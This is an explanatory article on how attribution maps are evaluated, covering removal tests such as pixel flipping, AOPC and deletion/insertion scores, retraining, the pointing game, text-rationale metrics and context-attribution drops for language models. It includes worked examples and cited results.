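# Testing attribution maps by feature removal, retraining and the pointing game

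## What an attribution map claims and why it is hard to check

An attribution map gives each part of an input a score that estimates how much that part contributed to a single prediction by a machine-learning model. The parts may be pixels or larger patches of a photograph, or the words of a text. Developers use these maps to look for faults in a model, and a doctor might use one to see which region of a scan led to a suggested diagnosis. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute the scores, and the results often disagree, so a separate line of research tests the maps themselves.

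Most of that research concerns image classifiers. An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixels of a photograph, returns a number for each category it has learned, and predicts the category with the highest number. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) uses a classifier called Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One of the paper's pictures shows a junco, a small bird. An attribution method takes the network and this picture and produces a second picture of the same size, in which the brightness or colour of each pixel shows its score. A viewer can easily make out the bird in several of the resulting maps.

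Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) formalized the claim behind such a map in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Let F be the function that the network computes, from an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) to a score between 0 and 1. An attribution is a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x), relative to a baseline input x′. The baseline represents the absence of evidence, and for images it is often a black picture. They included it because people identify a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. The claim is about the model, so a high attribution on the beak means that the beak raised this network's score for "junco", whether or not an ornithologist would use the beak to identify the bird.

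### How the main methods compute their scores

The simplest method is the input gradient, the derivative of the category's score with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the score changes when the pixel changes slightly. It can miss a feature's contribution, as in the single-input network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit even though it alone raised the score from 0 to 1.

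Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues designed to repair this, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance the feature has moved:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the feature's score is their product, 1, which equals the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

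Gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled. SmoothGrad produces a cleaner map by adding random noise to several copies of the photograph and averaging their maps. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, so that positive and negative values no longer cancel. Guided Backpropagation produces cleaner maps by discarding negative values as the gradient calculation runs back through the network.

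Grad-CAM works on the network's last convolutional layer, whose coarse grids record where various patterns occur in the picture. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the category's score with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids together and keeps only the positive values. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, under fixed rules, until it reaches the pixels. The methods overlap. In *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note that one common version of LRP is equivalent, up to a scaling factor, to multiplying the gradient by the input.

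Occlusion and RISE need no gradients. Occlusion covers one pixel or patch at a time and records how far the score falls. RISE covers the picture with many random masks and rates each pixel by the average score when that pixel is visible. Both methods require the user to make choices that affect the map. Khakzar (2023) observes in *Rethinking Feature Attribution for Neural Network Explanation* that covering single pixels and covering patches produce markedly different maps of the same picture.

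Such differences are normal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of importance and 0 means no relation. A user with two conflicting maps needs some way to choose between them.

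### The missing answer key

A classifier is easy to check against labelled photographs, but attribution maps have no such labels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if we knew what was important to the model, we would not need to estimate it. Human annotators cannot supply the labels either. A person can draw a box around the junco, but cannot tell by looking which of its pixels affected the output of a network with millions of weights.

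Algebra does not identify the correct map either. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 unknown scores, and completeness gives only one equation, which requires the scores to add up to the change in output. Wang and colleagues point out that infinitely many maps satisfy it. Theorists add further requirements, such as a score of zero for any feature the model ignores, but these can still leave more than one possible map.

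This is true even of functions we can fully understand. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example F = min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number, and so sets the output, everywhere on the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages over every order in which the features could be added, gives ½ to each, because neither can raise the output alone. Both sets of attributions add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is somewhat subjective. Khakzar imagines a network that can recognise a Persian cat with full confidence from either its ears or its whiskers. Covering either feature alone leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removes one feature at a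 time gives neither any credit, although the network must have used at least one of them.

There is no known correct map to check an attribution map against, for two reasons: large networks are opaque, and "contribution" has several reasonable definitions. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that asking which of two maps is correct is usually an ill-posed question. That seems right for cases like the minimum function. But a map that gives high scores to pixels the network provably ignores is wrong on any sensible definition.

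### Strange maps, strange models

Without an answer key, it is natural to judge a map by whether it makes sense. But if the map for a bird photograph highlights the branch and not the bird, the method may have failed, or it may have correctly shown that the classifier learned to associate branches with juncos. Sundararajan and colleagues found a milder case in a picture of a cabbage butterfly, where Integrated Gradients gave credit to the leaf as well as the insect. They thought the leaf might well have contributed, since an object's setting can be real evidence for a classifier. They also reported that they could think of no empirical test that would separate errors in the model, errors in the attribution method, and side effects of altering the input for the test.

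This ambiguity matters in medicine. Khakzar and colleagues rebuilt a network that classifies pneumonia from chest images about as well as radiologists do, and found that in many cases the features it used did not correspond to the disease. In the same line of work, gradient maps and class activation maps (the forerunner of Grad-CAM) highlighted different regions. A clinician shown only the more reassuring map could trust a model that relies on an irrelevant feature of the image.

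A sensible-looking map is not safe evidence either, because people recognise an outline and take it for an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of the trained Inception v3 with random ones, block by block from the output end down, until nothing it had learned remained. They recomputed the maps at each stage. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should, but the Guided Backpropagation maps did not. With Integrated Gradients, the order of the signed scores lost nearly all relation to the original almost as soon as the top layers were random, yet the outline of the bird remained visible after many blocks. They also ran a plain edge detector, which uses no model and no training data, over the same kind of photographs, and its output looked strikingly like some of the maps.

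### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. For an attribution map, faithfulness is how well the scores match what the model used, and plausibility is how well they match what a person would call the relevant evidence.

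Wang and colleagues describe a case in which a map can be plausible without being faithful. It builds on an observation by Ribeiro and colleagues of a model that used the snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. Such a model labels a photograph of a husky in snow "wolf". Guided Backpropagation, which tends to reconstruct the input picture, may highlight the husky. That map is plausible because a person asked about the animal would also look there, but it is unfaithful because the snow caused the error. A faithful map would highlight the snow, and most viewers would think the map was broken.

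Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They give the same warning about studies that measure whether explanations help people do a task, using an invented text classifier as an example. Its explanations highlight random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users quickly learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection with how the classifier works.

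Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still uses the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, applying it to language models, where the scores attach to words or word fragments. Sun adds utility, meaning whether an explanation helps its user reach a goal, as a third quality to measure separately. There is some dispute over whether plausibility is worth pursuing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats it as the power to convince, whether or not the model was correct or the explanation faithful, and considers pursuing it an ethical problem. A map that people must read can hardly do without some plausibility, but the danger is that readers will take it as evidence of faithfulness.

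Jacovi and Goldberg caution that any map simplifies the model, so there will always be inputs on which the map misrepresents it. They therefore argue for measuring how faithful a method is on particular models and tasks instead of passing or failing it. They also observe that reading a heat map as a faithful account assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently, which neighbouring pixels rarely do. For example, a dog is still recognisable when two pixels are missing from the image.

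### Three questions about the same map

Researchers rely on indirect tests, and the common ones test three different things. Pixel flipping and similar methods test whether the trained model's output depends on the features that the map ranks highest, by removing those features and measuring how the output changes. ROAR (Remove And Retrain) tests whether the features carry information that a network needs to learn the task, by training a new network on pictures that lack them. The pointing game tests whether the features lie where a person would point, by checking whether the map's highest point falls on the object that people have marked.

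The answers can differ widely for the snow-reliant classifier, whose faithful map puts all its weight on the snow. Painting out the snow should lower the trained model's score for "wolf", so the map does well on the first question. A new network trained on pictures without snow may learn to tell the animals apart by their muzzles and ears with little loss of accuracy. The map then looks poor on the second question, even though the original model did depend on snow. In the pointing game, the map's highest point lies outside the box around the dog, so the map scores a miss. Only the first question is directly about the model that the map describes. The second is largely about the data, and the third is about plausibility.

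### Control rankings

The score from each of the three tests means little without something to compare it with. Hooker and colleagues use two control rankings, which order the pixels of an image without using the model. One is random, and the other comes from a Sobel filter, a fixed formula that gives high scores where brightness changes sharply, mostly at edges. They reason that a method with access to the trained network should beat both.

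One of their results shows why the floor matters. A ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, labelled 76.68% of unaltered ImageNet test pictures correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy dropped to 0.5%. If an experimenter removed the 90% of pixels that a map ranked highest and saw a similar drop, they might credit the map with finding the important pixels, even though removing random pixels lowers accuracy just as much. Under ROAR, the input gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than either control on any of the three image collections that Hooker and colleagues used. The pointing game also needs controls, because photographers tend to put their subject near the middle of the frame, and a map that always chose the central pixel would score a fair number of hits.

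A map that beats the random ranking contains some information about the image, but that information may come from the structure of the photograph rather than from the model. The edge filter tests for this because it uses only the photograph. A tie with the edge filter is harder to interpret, because edges trace the shapes of objects and the classifier may depend on them, in which case a faithful map would resemble an edge map. Adebayo and colleagues help resolve this ambiguity by scrambling the network's weights, which removes everything it learned. If the map stays the same, its resemblance to an edge map cannot be due to what the classifier had learned about edges.

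## Removing features from the trained model and watching its output

Scrambling a network's weights can show that a map does not depend on the model, but a map that passes this test may still rank the wrong pixels highest. Removal tests check the ranking. If a map correctly identifies the features that raised the score for "junco", removing them from the photograph should lower the score more than removing any others.

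A classifier that expects a fixed number of pixels cannot accept an image with missing pixels, so removing a pixel means replacing its value with another, such as black, the average colour or random noise. The resulting image may be unlike anything in the training data, and this distribution shift can by itself lower the classifier's score.

### Pixel flipping

Bach and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, ran an early version of the test on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They were proposing LRP and wanted to know whether its maps matched the network's behaviour. Nearly every pixel in these images is either black or white. With white coded as −1 and black as 1, they could reverse a pixel by multiplying its value by −1. The procedure has four steps:

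1. Compute the map for an image and the class of interest.
2. Sort the pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Flip them in that order, a batch at a time (1% of all pixels in the paper's illustrations).
4. After each batch, run the unchanged network and record its output for the original class.

When Bach and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels first, the output for the true class, averaged over all ten digits, fell quickly, and the network eventually predicted a different digit. The output fell much more slowly when they started with the pixels whose scores were closest to zero.

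Some of the high-scoring pixels were blank. The gap on the left side of a 3 is evidence that the digit is not an 8, and filling in the highest-scoring blank pixels turned threes into eights. The procedure can also check negative scores. Bach and colleagues took threes, computed the map for the class "8", and flipped the pixels that counted most against that class. Partway through, the network began to classify the threes as eights. When they did the same to fours with 9 as the target, the output for 9 rose only moderately, because the flips left a noisy blob on top of a stick.

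Flipping pixels works on images of digits because black and white are natural opposites. Photographs have no such opposite, and Bach and colleagues warned that covering part of one with a grey box may hide a flower but not a grey road or a koala's fur.

### Region perturbation and the area over the curve

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to colour photographs. They removed regions of 9 by 9 pixels by filling each with random colours. They reasoned that a region matters if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score, so the replacement should not be specially chosen.

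Let r₁, r₂, …, r_L be the regions in the order the map ranks them, and let g be the operation that overwrites a region. The altered pictures follow one from another:

x⁽⁰⁾ = x, and x⁽ᵏ⁾ = g(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, r_k) for k = 1, …, L

Samek and colleagues call this order "most relevant first", or MoRF. With f as the network's score for the class it originally predicted, they summarise the results by the area over the perturbation curve:

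AOPC = 1/(L+1) × ⟨ Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ] ⟩

The angle brackets stand for the mean over all images. Each term in the sum is how far the score has fallen after k removals, so AOPC is the average fall over the whole sequence. A large fall at the first step counts again at every later step, so a good ranking has a higher AOPC even if every ranking ends with the same image.

Suppose a picture has four patches that contribute 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 to an output of 1. The output is the sum of the contributions, and a removed patch contributes 0.

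| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, largest contribution removed first | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Output, smallest contribution removed first | 1 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |

Removing the patches in the right order gives falls of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 and 1, which sum to 3.25, so the AOPC is 3.25 / 5 = 0.65. The reverse order gives 1.75 / 5 = 0.35. A random order averages 0.5, so even a perfect map scores only 0.15 above chance. If each patch contributed 0.25, every order would give 0.5, and even a faithful map would score no better than a random one.

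The test also ignores the sizes of the scores. A map that scores the patches 0.9, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 badly exaggerates the first patch, but its AOPC is still 0.65 because the order is right.

Samek and colleagues used 5,040 photographs from each of three collections: ImageNet and two scene collections, SUN397 and MIT Places. They removed the top 100 regions, 15.7% of each picture, and repeated this ten times to even out the random colours. They compared three kinds of map with a random ranking. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections. Deconvolution, a relative of Guided Backpropagation, came second. Sensitivity maps, which use the size of the input gradient, came third and did worse than the random ranking on SUN397.

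That ranking is now mainly of historical interest, but some details still matter. The maps beat the random ranking by much less on the two scene collections than on ImageNet. Samek and colleagues explain that cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere, which brings them close to the case of four equal patches. They used the same classifier, trained on MIT Places, for both scene collections. The sensitivity maps beat the random ranking on MIT Places, at least for the first removals, but not on SUN397. Samek and colleagues suspect that gradients are less informative on SUN397 because its pictures differ from those the classifier learned from. A method's place in the table can therefore depend on the test pictures.

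Bach, the first author of the LRP paper, is also an author of this comparison. Samek and colleagues argue that the test gives LRP no special advantage because it doesn't use LRP's rules and assumes only that a good map ranks regions by relevance. This is a fair point, but the sensitivity maps discard the sign of the gradient, so a region that counts against the predicted class can rank near the top, and removing it may raise the score. Samek and colleagues also say that sensitivity analysis addresses a slightly different problem.

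AOPC values from different networks are hard to compare, because a higher value on a better network may be due entirely to the network and not to the attribution method. In another experiment, Samek and colleagues tracked a network as it trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and found that AOPC rose along with accuracy. They suggested that AOPC might therefore be used to judge networks without labelled pictures.

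### Deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced two scores that researchers still use widely. To compute the deletion score, the experimenter blackens pixels from highest-ranked to lowest, a fixed number at a time, until the whole picture is black. The score is the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability against the fraction of pixels removed. If the map is good, the probability falls early, so a lower score is better.

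For the insertion score, the experimenter starts with a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and restores the original pixels, highest-ranked first. The score is again the area under the curve, but now higher is better because a good map makes the probability climb early.

In the four-patch example, each removal takes away a quarter of the picture. With the points joined by straight lines, removing the patches in the right order gives a deletion area of 0.25 × (½ + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.05) = 0.3125. The reverse order gives 0.6875. Adding the patches to an empty picture in the right order gives outputs of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 and 1, for an insertion area of 0.6875.

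Deletion area and AOPC measure nearly the same thing when removal continues until every feature is gone. With many small steps, AOPC approaches the starting output minus the deletion area. But if the network gives its predicted class a probability of only 0.3, the deletion area will probably be small whatever the map looks like, and a reader could mistake that for evidence of a good map. AOPC measures the drop from the starting output, so a low starting output limits how high AOPC can be.

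Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred background for insertion and a constant value for deletion, so the two scores differ in their replacement values as well as their direction. On a plain background, inserted pieces of a photograph have sharp outlines, and an oval piece might lead the classifier to predict a balloon. Blurring softens the outlines, and every method they tried got higher insertion scores with the blurred background. They kept the constant value for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

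These are the scores they reported for a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.7267 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.6940 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.6766 |
| Sliding-window occlusion | 0.1421 | 0.6618 |

LIME removes random combinations of image segments and fits a linear formula to the model's responses. RISE did best on both the first classifier and the second, VGG16. The comparison did not include a random ranking, so it shows which method did better but not how much better any of them did than chance.

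RISE and LIME may have an advantage in this test because they build their maps by hiding parts of the picture and recording the output, which is close to what the test does. This similarity doesn't guarantee a good score, since sliding-window occlusion also hides parts of the picture and came last on both scores with both classifiers. Still, when a removal-based method wins a removal test, the result mostly shows that the method predicts the effects of removal well.

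### Necessary features and sufficient features

A steep fall in output under MoRF means that the top-ranked features were necessary, in the sense that the model could not maintain its output without them even with the rest of the picture in place. Removing the least relevant features first (LeRF) tests sufficiency. If the output stays high while most of the picture disappears, the few remaining features were sufficient.

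Insertion tests sufficiency as well. With the same replacement value, inserting only the top ten patches produces the same picture as removing all the others. The insertion curve is therefore the LeRF curve in reverse, and the two have the same area.

When patches' contributions add up, necessity and sufficiency go together, so the same order is best for both deletion and insertion. When patches are redundant, the best orders can differ. For example, patches A and B show the same evidence, which adds 0.8 to the output if at least one of them is visible, while patch C adds 0.15 and patch D adds 0.05. The best order for deletion is A, B, C, D, with an area of 0.4375, because the output cannot fall far until both A and B are gone. For insertion, adding B right after A doesn't raise the output, so the best order is A, C, D, B, with an area of 0.8125 compared with 0.7625 for A, B, C, D. But A,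 C, D, B has a far worse deletion area of 0.7875, and no ranking of these four patches is best on both scores.

Published comparisons show similar reversals. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports insertion and deletion scores for 100 ImageNet pictures. RISE led on insertion with 0.50, while LRP and DeepLIFT, another method that works backwards from the output, had 0.28. On deletion, LRP and DeepLIFT led with 0.014, and RISE had 0.044. Scores varied a good deal between pictures (the standard deviation of RISE's insertion score was 0.26), but a user would still have picked a different method depending on the score used.

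*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) attributes part of the conflict between deletion and insertion scores to the sharpness of the maps. A map concentrated on a few small regions makes the output drop quickly under deletion, while a more diffuse map adds useful secondary detail as insertion rebuilds the picture. As the grid behind one method's maps became finer, its deletion score improved from 0.097 to 0.090 and its insertion score worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. The paper favors deletion because its early steps stay close to the real photograph, whereas insertion starts far from it.

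In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) compared six attribution methods on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and found that deletion and insertion gave contradictory results. They suggest that the two scores may not measure faithfulness at all, but the contradiction alone is not enough to support this. In the example with the duplicated patch, removal has no side effects and both scores are correct, yet they favour different rankings. Nielsen and colleagues also make a stronger objection, that the networks never learned to interpret pictures with replaced pixels.

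Some methods now aim for sufficiency directly. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) search for a small set of pixels that preserves a chosen output when other material replaces the rest. They point out that the output may be very sensitive to a pixel even when the same information is available elsewhere in the picture. They still report the insertion and deletion scores that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced eight years earlier.

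### Removing one feature at a time

A single-deletion test removes one feature i, records the fall dᵢ in the output, and puts the feature back before removing the next. The result is the correlation between these falls and the map's scores aᵢ. Nielsen and colleagues call this kind of correlation "fidelity". Each altered picture differs from the original in only one place, so it usually stays closer to the training data than a half-erased one. Some researchers also run the test on a network trained to handle missing features.

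Unlike AOPC, an ordinary correlation takes the sizes of the scores into account. For the four additive patches, the correlation is 1 for a map with the exact contributions and 0.87 for the exaggerated map, which gives the first patch 0.9. Computing the correlation is slow because the model has to run separately for each feature. Treating each pixel as a feature would require 50,176 runs for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which is one reason to work with patches.

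The test goes wrong when features interact. Patches A and B are duplicates, so removing either one alone changes nothing, and the falls in output for the four patches are 0, 0, 0.15 and 0.05. A map that splits the shared credit evenly, as the Shapley value would, gives the patches 0.4, 0.4, 0.15 and 0.05. Its correlation with the falls is −0.66. A map that gives A and B nothing and leaves the other two scores unchanged would get a correlation of 1, even though the model relies on A and B for most of its output. Khakzar's hypothetical cat, recognisable from either its ears or its whiskers, would produce the same error.

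Removing features cumulatively detects this mistake. With the map that gives A and B no credit, the test removes C and D first, and the deletion area is 0.7375, against 0.4375 for the map that splits the credit. But the cumulative test cannot show how to divide credit between two features that work only in combination, because removing the first destroys the whole effect and removing the second changes nothing further. Single deletion assigns the full effect to each feature, so the two drops add up to twice the actual change.

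### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency in text

Researchers who study text classifiers use the same ideas under different names. In *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a rationale r is the set of words that an explanation selects from an input x. If m(x)ⱼ is the model's probability for its predicted class j, then:

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x without r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r alone)ⱼ

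High comprehensiveness means that the model lost confidence without the selected words, so those words were necessary. For sufficiency, a low score is better, because it means that the selected words alone kept the probability close to its original value. The sufficiency score is negative if the model is more confident without the rest of the text.

Many attribution methods score every word and do not select a rationale. DeYoung and colleagues therefore average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, a version of AOPC that suits texts of different lengths. They tested it on seven datasets and included random rankings. The table gives the results for two: film reviews, which the model classifies as positive or negative, and e-SNLI, where it predicts whether one sentence follows from another. Attention, the first method listed, uses the weights that the network assigns to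 words when it combines them.

| Ranking | Film reviews: comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Film reviews: sufficiency (lower is better) | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness (higher is better) | e-SNLI: sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

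LIME is best in all four columns. As with images, the best method is the one that learns its scores from altered inputs. Attention on e-SNLI shows why both measures are useful. It is slightly better than random on comprehensiveness but clearly worse on sufficiency, so reporting only comprehensiveness would have made it look better than it is.

The test also requires a model that does its task well. On a dataset of articles about clinical trials, where the classifier performed poorly, the attention ranking had a comprehensiveness of −0.002 and the random ranking −0.001. DeYoung and colleagues observe that rankings tend to differ little on models that do badly at their task. When a map scores about the same as a random ranking, the cause may therefore be a weak classifier rather than a bad map.

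### The top-k drop for language models

A language model that answers a question from a supplied document produces a whole passage of text, so there is no single class score to watch. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use the probability of the answer the model originally gave. They divide the document, or context, into sources, usually sentences, and an attribution method scores each one. With C for the context, Q for the question and R for the answer:

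top-k drop = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without the k highest-scoring sources, Q)

A drop of about 0.69 in the natural log-probability of the original answer means that the answer has become half as probable. The experimenter can delete sentences from the document without choosing a replacement value, although the shortened document may still read oddly.

For k = 1, removing each source in turn and picking the one with the largest effect gives the best possible result by definition. For larger k, this is no longer guaranteed, because two sentences may repeat each other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore add a second measure, the linear datamodeling score. They delete random sets of sources, predict each outcome by adding up the scores of the remaining sources, and compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual probabilities. This tests the scores on many combinations,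 but it still assumes that contributions add up. That assumption sometimes holds, as in an example with a 98-sentence context about Antarctica. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and deleting both changed the method's transformed probability by close to the sum of their separate effects.

By 2025 the top-k drop had become a standard measure for this task. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) compared methods by removing the top five sources on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For the reasoning model, the sources included parts of its own intermediate reasoning. A plain average of the attention weights did badly on Phi-3.5-mini, but a learned weighting came close to methods that need dozens of deletions for every answer. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025)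 includes a random control. In one comparison, removing three segments caused a drop of 0.107 when they were chosen at random and between 0.802 and 0.917 when they were chosen by the three attribution methods.

The top-k drop measures only necessity. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, measure necessity and sufficiency separately. They calculate how much the full context improves answer accuracy over no context, then measure what share of that gain the top-ranked segments recover on their own (sufficiency) and what share disappears when those segments are removed (necessity). On Llama 3 8B, the top segment chosen by the TokenShapley method recovered 46% of the gain, but removing it eliminated only 6%, evidently because other segments carried much of the same information.

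A language model may also have the information in a passage stored in its weights. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a page of software documentation that correctly answers a question the model could have answered without it. Deleting the page barely changes the output, so the page gets a score near zero. They compared the rankings that four methods produced before and after a model was trained further on relevant material. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement was between 0.36 and 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. They count this change in rankings as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer does so whether or not the model had already learned the answer.

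*ContextCite*, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, takes the opposite view, that a correct attribution should give the context no credit if the model answered from what it learned in training. This is the better position if faithfulness concerns what the model used, though "used" is hard to define when either the context or the training would have been enough. An experimenter can remove both copies of a duplicated patch in a photograph, but editing a prompt can't delete a fact from the model's weights. A small drop after removing a passage may therefore mean that the passage was irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content. Asking the question again with no context helps to tell these apart, because a model that still answers correctly did not need the passage.

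## How the manner of removal changes the score

Replacing pixels in a photograph hides evidence, which is the purpose of a removal test, but it also causes distribution shift, meaning the altered image differs from those the classifier was trained on. If the score for "junco" falls after black squares cover the beak, the classifier may have relied on the beak, or it may handle black squares badly. The test measures only the fall in score, so it cannot separate the two causes.

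This is the main objection to removal tests, and it led Hooker and colleagues to retrain a network on the altered pictures before measuring its accuracy. Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, kept the trained model and tried to isolate the effect of distribution shift. They removed square patches at random, in six sizes from 32 by 32 pixels down to single pixels, and compared the results across sizes with the same share of the picture removed. A random order does not favour important features, so they attributed any difference between sizes almost entirely to distribution shift. When removed pixels were set to zero, the classifier's confidence fell faster with smaller patches.

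Removing single pixels scattered over 15% of a photograph did more harm than removing 32-by-32 blocks, and lost evidence can hardly explain the difference. The scattered pixels hide very little, because a viewer can fill in each one from its neighbours, whereas one block can cover a bird's whole head.

### What goes in the gap

Filling the removed area with black or any other constant colour erases the original values completely but leaves hard edges, and the classifier may respond to the resulting shapes as if they were features it learned in training. A constant colour also hides nothing where the picture already has that colour, as with Bach and colleagues' grey box on a koala. The average colour of the training pictures has both faults, though its edges are usually milder because it contrasts less with its surroundings than black does. Random noise avoids the problem of matching colours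 but adds a grainy texture that photographs rarely have.

Blurring a patch, by contrast, keeps the picture close to the training data, but rough colours and shapes survive. Wang and Wang point out that a slow fall in confidence under blur may mean only that the evidence is still partly visible. Noisy linear imputation, which estimates each pixel from its neighbours, falls somewhere between blur and a constant colour. A generative model could fill the gap with something more natural, such as leaves where the bird's head was. But it might restore the head based on the rest of the bird, and the score would then depend on the generative model's output as well as on the classifier.

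The experimenter therefore has to balance removing the features completely against keeping the picture ordinary-looking. Wang and Wang found that larger patches ease this trade-off. As the patches grew, the results for zeros and for blur became more similar. They argue that when the two agree, the features are gone and the damage is small. This check is sensible, but larger patches reduce the resolution of the test. Their main comparison used a grid of 7 by 7 patches, which may be too coarse to distinguish a map that marks the beak from one that marks the eye.

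### How far the rankings move

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues scored nine attribution methods and three control maps on 2,000 ImageNet pictures. They ran six faithfulness measures on a ResNet-50 with four replacement values: black, white and two kinds of random value. For each measure, they used Kendall's τ to compare the rankings of the methods under different replacement values. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

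For Pixel Flipping, which removes pixels in small batches, τ fell below 0.2 for some pairs of replacement values. At 0.2, about 40% of all pairs of methods are ranked in the opposite order, so two laboratories that ran this test with different replacement values could recommend different methods. Selectivity, which removes patches of 14 by 14 pixels, was the most stable measure, and its τ stayed above 0.85 throughout.

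The effect also depends on which attribution methods the experimenter compares. When Wang and Wang removed single pixels, the replacement value completely changed the results for the input gradient and Integrated Gradients, but mattered much less for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's maps are smooth, so its top-ranked pixels cluster together, while those of the other two methods are scattered. A study that used only Grad-CAM and similar methods would find that the replacement value had little effect. Wang and Wang call it circular reasoning to use attribution methods to validate the test that is supposed to evaluate them.

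They therefore searched for the order of removal that gets the best possible score. Their search, TRACE, starts from some order of the patches and repeatedly swaps two of them. It keeps the swaps that improve the score, plus a few that don't, so that it can move on from an order that no single swap would improve. There are too many orders of 49 patches to check them all. With 16 patches, they could find the best set to remove at each step separately, which gives a limit that no single order can beat, and TRACE's score almost reached that limit.

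On a ResNet-18, Wang and Wang measured the gap between the LeRF and MoRF curves, where larger is better. TRACE scored between 31.7 and 33.8 depending on the replacement value, about twice as much as Grad-CAM, the best of the eight existing methods. Those eight ranked in the same order whether the replacement was zeros, the average colour or blur. The ranking was less stable on AlexNet, an older network, where RISE came fifth with one replacement value and first with the other two, although the margins were small. Wang and Wang conclude that the choice of replacement value can be negligible when removing patches. The Selectivity result supports this, but the AlexNet results suggest that the effect of the replacement value is still worth checking.

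Switching from deleting pixels to inserting them can reverse a method's ranking. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, computed deletion and insertion scores for eleven existing methods on 3,000 ImageNet pictures per network. Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score and the worst insertion score on VGG16 (0.039 and 0.098) and on ResNet-50 (0.065 and 0.154). Its speckled maps may explain both results. Blackening scattered pixels damages a photograph quickly, and restoring scattered pixels to a black background gives the classifier little it can recognise. If so, neither score is much evidence of whether the map is faithful.

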